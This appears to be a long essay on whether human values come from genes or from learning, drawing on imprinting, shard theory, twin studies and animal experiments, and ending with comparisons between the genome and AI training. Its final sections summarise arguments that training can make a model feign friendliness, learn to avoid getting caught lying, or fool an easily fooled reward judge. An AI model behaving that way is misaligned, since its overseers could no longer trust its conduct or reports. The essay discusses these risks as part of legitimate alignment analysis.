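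The usual explanation, the two-process theory, is that the innate attraction brings the chick close to a suitable object, and the chick then learns what that object looks like. This nearly always works in nature, because the first conspicuous thing a hatchling sees is likely to be its mother or a sibling, as Bolhuis's *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (1991) notes. The genetic instruction works like the phrase "my mother", which refers to a different hen for each chick.

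This fits Byrnes's scheme fairly well. He imagines that a gosling's brain has a predictor reserved for its mother. A crude innate detector trains the predictor between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then the learning rate drops permanently to zero. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and says he hasn't read much of the research. McCabe's review suggests that, at least in chicks, learning doesn't stop so completely. If chicks see a new object the day after training, their preference for the first one weakens. Early on, they also go through a phase of preferring slightly unfamiliar versions of the object, which presumably helps them learn what their mother looks like from behind. Within a day, the memory can survive the loss of the IMM, as long as the right side was intact during that time. Nobody knows where else the memory is stored, or how the urge to follow stays connected to it.

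Human newborns also pay special attention to face-like patterns, and researchers have proposed a similar two-process theory of how babies learn to recognize faces. But a baby's attachment to its parents may work quite differently from a chick's.

### What does "inaccessible" rule out?

Some of the disagreement with Turner is about words. One critic objected that somebody else might call Turner's roundabout method direct specification. Turner replied that he had defined his claim, which is that genes can't hardcode a circuit that fires when and only when a person is thinking about death. Quintin Pope added that the argument is consistent with genes influencing values by other means, such as rewarding the sensations that go with sex. On this reading, "inaccessible" means "accessible only indirectly", and imprinting isn't a counterexample, because it starts from things a chick can see.

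Another critic thought that Turner had left out the most important signals. Long before animals had a cortex, they had elaborate systems for regulating hunger, temperature and danger, which signal the state of the body through channels that genes can specify. When the cortex evolved, it learned to predict those signals, so its concepts are tied to the older systems from the start. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but he doubted that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The critic's point adds many signals that genes can use, and Byrnes's predictors show how a concept could become attached to them. But it doesn't explain a reaction to something like a sunk cost, which has no obvious bodily state of its own.

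A third critic proposed a general method he called proxy matching. An innate circuit needs only to match the intended concept better than it matches any other concept the brain is learning at the time. The learned concept can then take over from the circuit. This predicts characteristic mistakes in unusual surroundings, such as birds imprinting on a human or a glider. Turner asked what the proxy could be for "someone is cheating me", but every candidate he came up with seemed implausible. The critic's suggestions for anger and jealousy are little more than lists of cues, such as tone of voice and eye contact, so it is still an open question whether genes can refer to values like these.

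The absence of a learned prediction can also serve as a cue. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes how a young child might come to fear strangers, though Byrnes isn't sure that children work this way. An innate detector signals that an adult is present, and the default reaction is fear. If the child's predictors predict comfort from this adult, the fear switches off. The circuit therefore responds to strangers, even though no gene refers to any particular face and no neuron has to represent "stranger". An innate rule can pick out a fairly abstract category by combining a crude detector with what a predictor has or hasn't learned.

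Some concepts might also form in predictable places. A brain might learn to detect edges, then shapes, then people, each at a reliable position relative to the last. Turner replies that people born blind care about others, even though they use their cortex so differently that a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would connect to the wrong neurons. This shows that caring about others doesn't depend on such a circuit, but not that sighted people lack one, because evolution could have produced more than one mechanism for something so useful.

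Even if Turner is right about all of the wiring, it wouldn't follow that evolution left people's values open, because in ordinary surroundings an indirect route can be as dependable as a direct one. A chick that hatches under a hen will follow her. Its genes determine this about as firmly as if they contained a picture of her, but with much less information.

A drive aimed at a proxy can be told apart from one aimed at the concept itself only when the surroundings change, as when researchers get a chick to follow a red box. Nobody can run such experiments on children, but upbringing sometimes varies enough to give a hint. People who grow up together rarely feel sexual attraction to one another, whether or not they are related. The critic who proposed proxy matching also cites close relatives who grew up apart and lack the usual aversion. If that is right, the genes specify a sexual aversion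 to childhood companions. For most of human history, that would have protected nearly everyone from incest without any gene that refers to kinship.

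## Are human values mostly learned from modest priors?

A woman who grew up with an adopted brother had to learn everything she knows about him, from his face to his jokes. But if people have an innate aversion to sex with childhood companions, her genes largely determined that she would feel it toward him. Her aversion is mostly learned if "mostly" refers to the amount of information in it, but not if it refers to what determined the outcome. Similarly, adult values in general very probably contain far more information from experience than from the genome, but this doesn't imply that experience has most of the control over what people end up valuing. There is good evidence that genes have a lot of control too.

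### Two meanings of "mostly"

A toy learner shows how far apart information and control can be. It watches recordings of 1,000 places in a town and stores the average loudness of each as a one-byte number. Its whole reward function is one line of code:

reward = loudness

The learner values each place by the average reward there, so it comes to love the stadium, the building site and the noisiest bar. Another learner watches the same recordings, but its line of code is

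reward = −loudness

This one comes to love the library and the churchyard. Leaving ties aside, the two learners disagree about all 499,500 pairs of places.

The thousand stored numbers take up 8,000 bits if they don't compress, and the longer line of code is 18 characters, or 144 bits. So more than 98 percent of the information in either learner's values came from the recordings, yet one minus sign reversed all of those values.

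The share of information that a person learns can be written in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, with V for the adult's values and G for the genome:

share learned = K(V | G) / K(V)

K(V | G) is the length of the shortest program that produces V when G is available. Nobody can compute this for a person, but if Byrnes's guesses about lines of pseudocode are roughly right, the share is over 99 percent.

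Control has no equally standard measure, but a reasonable one is how much the outcome changes when one factor varies and the other stays fixed. The answer then depends on how much each factor varies and on how one describes the outcome. For example, if the noise-loving learner had watched recordings of another town, its list of favorite places would have been completely different, but the line of code would still have made them all loud.

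For simplicity, both learners watched the same recordings. If they could walk around freely, the one that loves quiet would stop going to the stadium and learn little about it. The innate difference would then have a larger effect, because it would also change the data each learner gets.

Prairie voles form lasting pairs and meadow voles generally don't. In *Enhanced Partner Preference in a Promiscuous Species by Manipulating the Expression of a Single Gene*, Lim, Young and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add a gene for a vasopressin receptor to one part of the forebrain in male meadow voles. The treated males came to prefer a familiar partner to a stranger, much as prairie voles do. The gene doesn't specify a partner, so each male still had to learn who she was, but it changed how much that mattered to him. The natural difference between the two species surely involves more than one gene,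 but the experiment shows how a small innate change can alter what an animal does with what it learns.

### Two kinds of shards

To illustrate how a learned value grows, Turner and Pope describe a baby that happens to get some juice from a pouch. At first the reward from the sugar strengthens little more than a reflex to grab nearby juice. As the baby's world model improves, this influence on its behavior begins to support plans, such as crawling to the kitchen. Turner and Pope call each such influence a "shard". An adult has many shards, each tied to situations like those in which it formed.

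This account can explain why values depend so much on context. A person may ruin a good suit to save a child drowning in front of them but give nothing to save a distant one. That is odd if the person has a single innate desire to save children, but it makes sense if the desire grew out of encounters with people nearby.

ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared shard theory with research on how people and animals learn. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, but it doesn't address top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less tied to specific contexts. For example, someone who stops eating meat because of an argument in a book changes their behavior at breakfast, in restaurants and at weddings at once, without having been rewarded separately in each place.

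Yudkowsky had used the word "shard" in a different sense. His essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes people as "a thousand shards of desire" made by evolution. Selection favored whatever left more descendants, but it could not give animals the goal of leaving descendants, because no animal before modern humans had the concept of genetic fitness. Instead it produced separate drives for things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sugar, sex, status and the company of friends. People now pursue those things for their own sake, and use contraception without feeling that it defeats the purpose of sex.

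The two accounts are partly compatible. Yudkowsky's shards are innate drives, while Turner and Pope's are learned from whatever the innate drives reward. A person could have a thousand innate shards and millions of learned ones. The accounts disagree about how numerous and detailed the innate drives are. The rough budget for these drives has room for a thousand, at 1,000 bits each.

### Miller's charge

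In his 2022 essay, Miller accuses shard theory of reviving the blank slate, the idea that nearly everything in the mind comes from upbringing and culture. He thinks the charge holds even though the theory includes innate reward circuitry, since even the strictest behaviorists of the 1920s accepted that sugar is rewarding because people evolved to taste it. In his view, a blank-slate theory is one that treats as little as possible as innate and attributes the rest to experience.

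Shard theory's developers were surprised by the charge. They replied that the theory is mainly about how genes can influence values, given that genes can't wire a drive directly to a learned concept, and not about how large that influence is. Pope's rough guess was that genes account for about half of the differences between people in any trait, including values. So the theory's supporters claim that people learn most of the *information* in their values, but they don't deny that genes have a lot of control over those values.

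Miller then separated two senses of "blank slate". A theory can be a blank slate mechanically, if it starts with a mostly untrained brain, or functionally, if it leaves out what problem a trait evolved to solve. He thought shard theory was more of a blank slate in the functional sense, which seems right, because Turner and Pope say much more about what happens after a reward than about which rewards there are. Knowing that ancestral humans had to detect cheats, choose mates and care for infants would at least suggest where to look for the missing reward signals. Turner and Pope also call the innate circuitry "crude", a description that needs more support than the theory gives it.

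### What the twin estimates show

Most of Miller's evidence comes from behavior genetics, which estimates how much genetic differences contribute to differences in behavior. The largest source he cites is a 2015 analysis that combined 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits, with more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically had very little effect. Miller lists political, religious and moral attitudes among the traits that are at least moderately heritable. He also cites an analysis of other animals, in which 476 heritability estimates for behaviors such as exploring, fighting and caring for young averaged 0.24.

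The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. In the usual model,

h² = A / (A + C + E)

where A is the variance due to genes whose effects simply add up, C is the variance due to whatever siblings share by growing up together, and E is everything else, including luck and errors in measurement. Byrnes explains in *Heritability: Five Battles* how researchers estimate these from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, and the total variance is set to 1, then

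A = 2(r₁ − r₂)  C = 2r₂ − r₁  E = 1 − r₁

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports personality data from 423 identical and 408 fraternal twin pairs, which can be used to try this. The researchers fitted a model in which no share could be negative, so their results can differ from those of the simple formula.

| Trait | Identical twins (r₁) | Fraternal twins (r₂) | A and C by the formula | A and C in the study |
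|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.38 and 0.21 | 0.38 and 0.21 |
| Self-directedness | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 and 0.20 | 0.29 and 0.22 |
| Harm avoidance | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.64 and −0.13 | 0.50 and 0 |
| Persistence | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.90 and −0.34 | 0.52 and 0 |

The formula works well for cooperativeness but fails for persistence, where it gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Byrnes attributes results like this to genes that matter only in combination. Identical twins share every combination, but fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the *pairs* of variants that differ between people, so they are less alike than the model predicts. He thinks such effects are especially important for personality and mental health.

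Those are personality traits, and values differ slightly from them. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of twins in early adulthood, found an average heritability of 0.34 across the traits and outcomes it measured, ranging from 0.12 to 0.60. Concern about the environment, which is clearly a value, had a heritability of 0.53. But *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern to leave a legacy, lists attitudes among the exceptions to the rule that a shared upbringing has little effect on adults.

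People also tend to marry those who agree with them. If attitudes are partly genetic, these couples' children are more genetically alike than usual, and the standard calculation counts the extra similarity as an effect of upbringing. *Missing compared to what?* describes an analysis by Martin and colleagues that accounted for this by adding data on spouses to Australian twins' answers to a fifty-item questionnaire on conservatism.

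Researchers disagree about whether twin studies overstate the influence of genes. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, twin studies put the heritability of most traits at 50 percent or more, while attempts to find the genes responsible have usually accounted for only 10 to 20 percent. The undiscovered genes may be rare or may work only in combination, or the twin estimates may be too high. This dispute matters little to the argument about innate drives, because heritability doesn't measure how much of a value is innate.

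### Why a universal drive has a heritability near zero

Thirst is about as clearly innate as any human trait, but if the genes behind it were the same in everybody, its heritability would be zero. Byrnes makes the same point with the number of arms a person has. Genes build arms, but most of the variation in their number comes from accidents, so the heritability of arm number is low.

Heritability can also be high for outcomes that no gene is "for". Byrnes mentions divorce, which depends on laws and customs but is heritable because personality and looks affect it. Turkheimer's book on nature and nurture repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society starves red-haired children and keeps them out of good schools. Genes for red hair would then predict low test scores. Turkheimer stresses in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that heritability is a property of a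 trait in a given population, not of the trait itself. It is a ratio of variances, which depend on the time and place.

If everyone had the same DNA, a value with a heritability of 0.5 would lose half its variance, and its standard deviation would shrink to about 71 percent of its current size. Some people would still be kind and others cruel. Nearly all would still love their children, but twin studies don't explain why, because they measure the sources of differences between people.

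So Miller's numbers refute the view that genes have no influence on which values a person develops, but not shard theory, because people can differ genetically in their reward functions and learn everything else. Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward) that genetic influence and learning naturally go together. Over the years people try out jobs, cities, friends and opinions, and settle into whatever their innate reward function makes appealing. People with similar reward functions will therefore often end up with similar values, even if they grew up in different families.

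This also explains why parents have less influence than one might expect. A parent can praise a child a few times a day, and the child may not even enjoy it. If the child finds defiant thoughts rewarding, the reward comes immediately, perhaps 3,000 times a day, and always for the right thought. (Byrnes made up these numbers as an illustration, and he doesn't know what kind of innate reward could single out defiant thoughts.)

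Miller thought the way heritability changes with age was a problem for shard theory. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood, and he expected a theory of learned values to predict a decline as experience accumulates. But Byrnes's account predicts a rise. In one of his examples, a girl has a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but she never encounters any while she lives at home. When she encounters them as an adult, they appeal to her, and the innate difference starts to show. The rise also fits Miller's account, so it isn't evidence for one account over the other.

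Genes might also shape values without changing the reward function. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that a small, weak child has more reason to fear aggressive people and dangerous sports, and might become anxious through ordinary learning. That anxiety would appear heritable in twin studies.

Twin studies illustrate that a small amount of information can have a large effect. The differences between one person's genome and the reference genome fit into less than 15 megabytes, and most of them probably do nothing. Yet these differences seem to account for about half of the variation in many traits.

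### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Researchers studying drives that everybody shares have to change what an animal experiences and see what it learns. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka did this with rhesus monkeys. Those born in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, but those raised in a laboratory generally aren't, so the fear itself is learned. Cook and Mineka wanted to know whether monkeys could learn to fear anything else just as easily.

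*Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989) describes an experiment in which laboratory-raised monkeys watched videotapes of other monkeys panicking. The tapes were edited so that the same panic appeared to be a reaction to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, some flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 sessions, the monkeys that had seen the snake or crocodile tapes were afraid of those toys, but the monkeys that had seen the flower or rabbit tapes had not become afraid of flowers or rabbits.

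In a follow-up published in 1990, Cook and Mineka tested whether the monkeys had simply noticed the snakes more. They used the same videotaped snakes and flowers as signals in a task where monkeys worked for food. The monkeys learned to tell the signals apart about as quickly with flowers as with snakes. So they could see the flowers and learn about them, but they didn't connect them with fear.

A commenter on *Heritability: Five Battles* describes later research suggesting that people innately tend to pay attention to snakes and spiders, rather than fear them. Someone who keeps noticing snakes is more likely to notice something frightening about them, or to remember a warning. This could still explain the monkeys if snakes draw extra attention only when another animal is frightened. Either way, something innate favors snakes over flowers. Slightly greater attention to snakes might take very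 little DNA to specify, and it would still influence what a young monkey learns from thousands of hours of watching its elders.

The monkeys' fear of snakes is mostly learned, in the sense that most of the information in it comes from experience, including what a snake looks like in detail, where snakes live and how frightened to be. But when the researchers gave the monkeys equally good evidence that flowers are dangerous, they didn't learn to fear flowers, so evidence alone didn't determine what they feared. The same seems to be true of people. In a 1965 survey, many American children said they feared snakes, lions or the dark, but few mentioned traffic, which was far more likely to kill them.

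### Raising different species in the same way

Another way to separate the effects of genes and upbringing is to raise animals of two species in the same way. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. Both wore clothes, ate from spoons and slept in beds. Gua did well at first, and by the end she and Donald each responded to roughly a hundred spoken phrases. But she never imitated human speech, though Donald imitated her by barking for food.

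Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, in their home from soon after her birth in 1947. Years of training taught her to say about four words, none of them clearly. Her upbringing did affect at least how she classified herself. When asked to sort photographs of people and animals into two piles, she put her own picture with the people and her chimpanzee father's with the animals.

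These cases show that growing up in a human home isn't enough to make a chimpanzee develop like a human, but they are weak evidence about values. Gua and Viki may have lacked the vocal control or learning ability for speech, regardless of their motives. Each case also involved only one animal, so we can't tell which behaviors were typical of the species and which reflected that animal's personality.

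Wolves and dogs make a better comparison, since they are close relatives and researchers have raised both by hand in larger numbers. In *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference* (2003), Miklósi and colleagues trained hand-raised wolves and dogs to get food from a container or by pulling a rope, then made the task impossible. The dogs soon looked back at the person behind them, while the wolves mostly kept trying by themselves. In *Attachment to Humans* (2005), Topál and colleagues compared 16-week-old dog and wolf pups using a test designed for human infants, in which a caretaker and a stranger take turns leaving the room. The dogs treated the caretaker differently from the stranger, as attached children do, but the hand-raised wolves didn't.

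However, Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Human-Directed Attachment Behavior in Wolves Suggests Standing Ancestral Variation for Human–Dog Attachment Bonds*. They raised 10 wolves and 12 dogs from the age of 10 days and gave them the same kind of test at 23 weeks. The wolves preferred the familiar person to the stranger as clearly as the dogs did, and that person's presence calmed them when they were nervous. So a wolf can become attached to a person, but whether it does may depend on details of its upbringing that matter less for dogs. If so, genes would control how easily the attachment forms rather than whether it is possible.

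A fox-breeding experiment suggests that such a change needs little evolution. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farm foxes that were a little less afraid of people. The pups had only brief contact with humans and no training, so that differences in tameness would reflect their genes. According to Lyudmila Trut's *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. By the twentieth generation, 35 percent did. Shard theory's developers also cite these foxes as evidence that innate reward circuitry varies between individuals, since otherwise Belyaev would have had nothing to select.

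Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2003), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics Is the First Law of Psychology*, report that upbringing made surprisingly little difference to voles' ability to navigate. Voles that spent their entire lives in cages 4,000 times smaller than a normal home range could find their way as well as their wild-caught parents, and the males kept their usual advantage over the females. Children raised in Germany and among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon likewise develop the ability to reason about predators and prey along the same path, although Shuar children have seen people hunt and kill animals hundreds of times by the age of five. Both examples concern skills, though, and a person can understand predators well without having any particular feelings about them.

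### Values that change within a lifetime

In 1996, 27 percent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that same-sex marriages should be legally valid. In 2025, 68 percent did. Byrnes cites this change as evidence that people keep learning what to value after childhood, though he exaggerates when he says that almost nobody opposes such marriages now. The gene pool of the United States can't have changed much in 29 years, and many of the people in the later poll were already adults in 1996. Experience must account for nearly all of the change, however heritable the attitude was in either year. Even a heritability of 0.5 is consistent with this, because heritability is a measure of the differences between people in a given year and doesn't cover influences that shift everyone in the same direction.

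Differences between cultures can be just as large. David Buss's *Sex Differences in Human Mate Preferences* (1989) reports a survey of what people in 37 samples from around the world wanted in a partner. On a scale from 0 to 3, Chinese respondents rated chastity at about 2.5 and Swedes at about 0.3. But in all 37 samples, men on average wanted a wife younger than themselves. An innate preference would explain that uniformity, though every society might instead share some other cause.

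*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports how people in 15 small-scale societies played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The average offer ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru, who do most of their work within the family, to 58 percent among the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews. None of the 15 groups behaved as purely selfish players would. So people in general appear to care about something besides their own payoff, but how much they consider fair, and to whom, depends heavily on where they grow up.

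The toy learner, likewise, would have an entirely different list of favorite places in a different town, but a reader could still work out from the lists alone that it likes noise. It is harder to say what stays the same in human values, since fairness, friendship and status take so many forms. Not every difference between cultures is evidence against innate drives, nor is every similarity evidence for them.

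### How modest are the priors?

Evolutionary psychologists have a general argument for expecting many innate drives, based on the philosopher David Hume's claim that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. A baby can see and hear what is there, but not whether it is good. An infant is something to protect for its mother, food for a leopard and a home for a louse. Looking at the infant would not tell a neutral learner which attitude to adopt, so something in the learner has to supply it.

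This establishes that a learner needs some innate valuations. To work out how many, evolutionary psychologists ask whether the standards people use in one area of life could develop from those they use in another. Locomotion doesn't need a separate drive, because walking gets people to things they already want. But people couldn't choose both food and friends well by the same standard, because they need to judge food by qualities such as calories and friends by qualities such as kindness. Evolutionary psychologists arrive at dozens of separate drives, each with several components, by applying this test to food, mates, children, rivals, disease, predators and other areas.

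The method is sensible but probably overcounts drives. A standard that can't be derived from another may still develop from a shared reward plus experience. Children who feel rewarded when others are pleased with them could acquire different standards for being a good friend, a good student and a good soldier. Showing that one of these standards needs its own drive would require showing that no realistic learner could acquire it from the others, and few such demonstrations exist.

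Evolutionary psychologists also expect the innate part to be limited, since genes can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Tooby and colleagues even call the stable features of the environment a second inheritance, which every child receives along with its genes.

That brings the evolutionary psychologists close to shard theory on the amount of innate information, even though they consider themselves opponents of the blank slate. The two sides disagree about how much experience can change what a person ends up valuing. If a child's surroundings have been much the same for 10,000 generations, selection has had time to adjust the genes until the usual outcome was useful. Tooby and colleagues even object to dividing a trait into genetic and environmental parts, since both are necessary for every trait.

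Their objection applies to a single person's trait, but not to asking how people's values would change if their surroundings changed and their genes stayed the same, or the reverse. Details, such as which neighbors, foods and customs a person loves, plainly depend mostly on surroundings. The animal experiments suggest that genes strongly influence broad concerns, such as caring about one's children or minding what others think, and no known culture has lacked these concerns. Values such as chastity and fairness fall in between, since the underlying concern is common but takes very different forms.

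The innate part of human values can fairly be called modest in size compared with everything an adult values. But "modest" is misleading if it suggests that the drives are few or simple, or that changing one would make little difference. The number of drives is still unknown. Evolutionary psychologists themselves complain that a century of research has made little progress toward an inventory, because researchers have too easily assumed that one motive comes from another without working out how.

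## What in AI training corresponds to the genome?

The genome's small size has implications for AI only if some part of an AI system resembles a genome, and writers disagree about which part. Some compare the genome to a trained model, others to the code that trains the model. Both groups put the genome at 775 megabytes, but they reach nearly opposite expectations about whether an AI could acquire humane values.

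A large language model is a neural network that produces text. What it does depends on its weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model works through a vast amount of text, mostly written by people, and predicts each next word or piece of a word. A loss function L measures how wrong the predictions were, and a method called gradient descent then changes every weight w by

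Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w increases, and η is the learning rate, as in Byrnes's predictors. So each weight moves in whichever direction would make the predictions better.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model answers questions or attempts tasks, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Once people start using the model, its weights normally stay fixed. It can still learn from examples and corrections within a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning.

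| In biology | Evolution as training | Genome as code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The engineers' design work |
| The genome | The trained weights | The code for the architecture, learning rule and reward function |
| An innate drive | A goal that training left in the weights | A term in the reward function |
| Within-lifetime learning | In-context learning | Training |
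| An adult's values | What the model pursues in a given conversation | What the trained weights make the model pursue |

### Evolution as training

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare evolution to AI training in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a reply to the book, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, they argue that people don't mind wearing condoms even though evolution optimized them purely for reproduction, so developers who train an AI toward some goal shouldn't expect it to end up wanting that goal.

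The comparison has a mathematical basis. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness, so natural selection moves a population in the direction that gradient descent would calculate, but much less efficiently.

Nothing in the condom argument depends on how big the genome is. Size comes in when Yudkowsky and Soares explain how the two processes differ, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

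1. Human ancestors who looked like good friends were more likely to survive and succeed.
2. A complete guide to lying would not fit into a handful of genes. Our ancestors also had to look honest long before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe.
3. Genes that build someone who really cares about friends are a simpler way to produce the same appearance, and natural selection strongly favors simple solutions.
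4. Gradient descent favors simplicity less strongly and can store huge numbers of conversational patterns. It can therefore make a model look friendly in each situation without making it care about anyone.

On this view, the human genome's small size is a reason to expect AIs to be *less* kind than people, even if they were trained in a perfect simulation of a hunter-gatherer band.

The simulated cheetah offers some support, since it moved more naturally when its connections had to be encoded in a small genome. But a small genome isn't enough to produce kindness. A lion's genome is about as small as ours, and lions routinely kill one another's cubs, an example Yudkowsky and Soares give themselves.

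Their argument also leaves out simple options between a complete guide to lying and sincere honesty. A genome too small for elaborate innate deception could still easily encode a drive to be honest that switches off around enemies, since each innate link takes only about 23 bits. Byrnes's account of compassion includes such a switch, the friend-or-enemy signal that turns sympathy into spite.

### How weights differ from a genome

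In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Patel objected to comparing evolution with pretraining. He told Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI in its early days, that a model's weights are literally a brain, while a sperm and an egg contain no brain. Patel concluded that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge.

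Karpathy largely agreed, although he calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in, from which reinforcement learning can go further. He thinks pretraining teaches the model facts and, separately, develops internal circuits for solving problems and learning in context. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving part, which he calls the cognitive core. Such a core would match the genome better than today's weights do, but nobody has isolated one.

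One version of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times what one set of human chromosomes can store.

A company can also copy a model's weights exactly, so unlike a child, each copy starts with everything the original learned. Patel suggested to Adam Marblestone, a former researcher on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, that it makes sense to build more into minds that can be copied, since nobody has to train each copy again.

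Gradient descent also acts directly on the weights that produced a behavior, while natural selection can change behavior only indirectly, through genes that take effect over years of growth and learning. However, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that selection has the advantage of being able to try out whole new ways of building an organism. Gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a structure that engineers have fixed.

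### Condoms, ice cream and tame foxes

Developers can stop training, test a model, and change the data or the reward before they continue. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that this undermines the condom argument. His reasons are that evolution could not make people value genetic fitness, a concept they didn't yet have, and that it could not act against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Human values, by contrast, appear throughout an AI model's training data, and developers can penalize behavior they don't want.

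The reply works for behavior that developers can detect, but the rest is harder. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains that penalizing an AI for lying is in practice the same as penalizing it for getting caught lying, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second a bad one. The penalty applies only when something detects the lie.

Pope raises a further objection to the condom argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), an essay about whether AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead. People who use condoms today grew up in the modern world. They did not train on the savanna and then move to a city, as the argument implies. In Pope's analogy, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, with much the same innate machinery but very different experience.

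This is right, so the condom is a poor example of how a finished model will behave in unfamiliar situations. It is still a useful warning about reward functions, because the innate reward for sex no longer leads reliably to children. Similarly, a reward function that engineers reuse in a new environment could stop producing the results they intended.

The reply to the book suggests that training a model on a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A breeder, like a developer, selects for an intended result. Belyaev's foxes are then a relevant example, and a more hopeful one than human use of condoms, because he selected for tameness and got foxes that sought out human company. But his choices still had to act through the fox genome. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a small genome favors real friendliness over a convincing act, the foxes' genome was a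 helpful bottleneck that a language model lacks.

### Genome as code

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposed the alternative, using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) The genome corresponds to the code for training and running the program, a person's lifetime of learning to the training, and an adult to the trained player. Evolution has no counterpart in the software, because engineers wrote the code.

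The comparison assumes that people will go on designing learning algorithms. Byrnes notes that people designed all the well-known ones. He explains that automated search is best at producing algorithms that take little computing power to run but are very complicated, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take a supercomputer weeks to run but rests on a few simple principles. *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a question posted on LessWrong, draws a similar distinction. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting connections and its rules of learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a rule of learning, which engineers chose.

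Pope adds that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then takes one step, and death erases whatever the person didn't pass on through culture. AI companies work differently. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, then put most of its resources into a single large run, which looks far more like one lifetime than like the history of a species.

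A training program, like a genome, stays small by reusing one design. As Marblestone told Patel, a network with eight layers takes little more Python code than one with three.

The genome's small size is encouraging in this comparison because it suggests that engineers could need only a fairly short reward function. Pope writes in *My Objections* that the way human values form "is not that complex" and relies on principles close to those of current AI.

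A short reward function can still be hard to find. A list of 10,000 innate links takes up about 30 kilobytes, and there are 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that length. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the human set, and it selected drives by whether they led to descendants, as it did for lions.

Small errors in a reward function can also have large effects, as the minus sign did for the learner that sought noise. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program that would become very good at losing if engineers swapped its rewards for winning and losing. He thinks that a powerful AI with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows the right one.

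### What language models have instead of drives

The genome-as-code comparison fits a game-playing program better than a language model. During pretraining, a language model's only objective is to predict text, and nothing in that objective resembles hunger or the wish for company. Marblestone told Patel that the AI field prefers mathematically simple objectives like this one. He suspects that evolution built many specialized objectives, which train different parts of the brain and switch on at different ages.

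The brain also keeps its reward function for life. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that evolution "built a teacher inside the same brain" as the learner. Adults still feel hunger and shame, and still learn from them. Developers use a language model's reward function during training but don't include it in the finished model, which keeps whatever habits the rewards produced.

In some ways, developers have an easier job than evolution did. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes how companies already base language models' rewards on written documents. A document sets out how the model should behave (Anthropic calls its version a constitution), and another language model interprets it to produce a training signal.

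A company that writes its reward document after pretraining avoids Turner's problem, which is that genes can't refer to concepts a brain has yet to learn. By then both the model and its judge have been trained on millions of sentences about honesty, so the word "honest" in the document can refer to a concept they have already learned.

The document is short, but the full reward function also includes the judge's weights, which determine what counts as honest in each case and may take up hundreds of gigabytes. If the judge is easy to fool, training rewards answers that fool it, even if the document is well written.

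### Learning from human text

Neither evolution nor childhood learning has a good counterpart to the text used to train a language model. Evolution did not start with a record of the values it would produce. Children learn from other people, but they already have human drives when they do. A language model is trained on an enormous record of human values, written by people who already had those drives.

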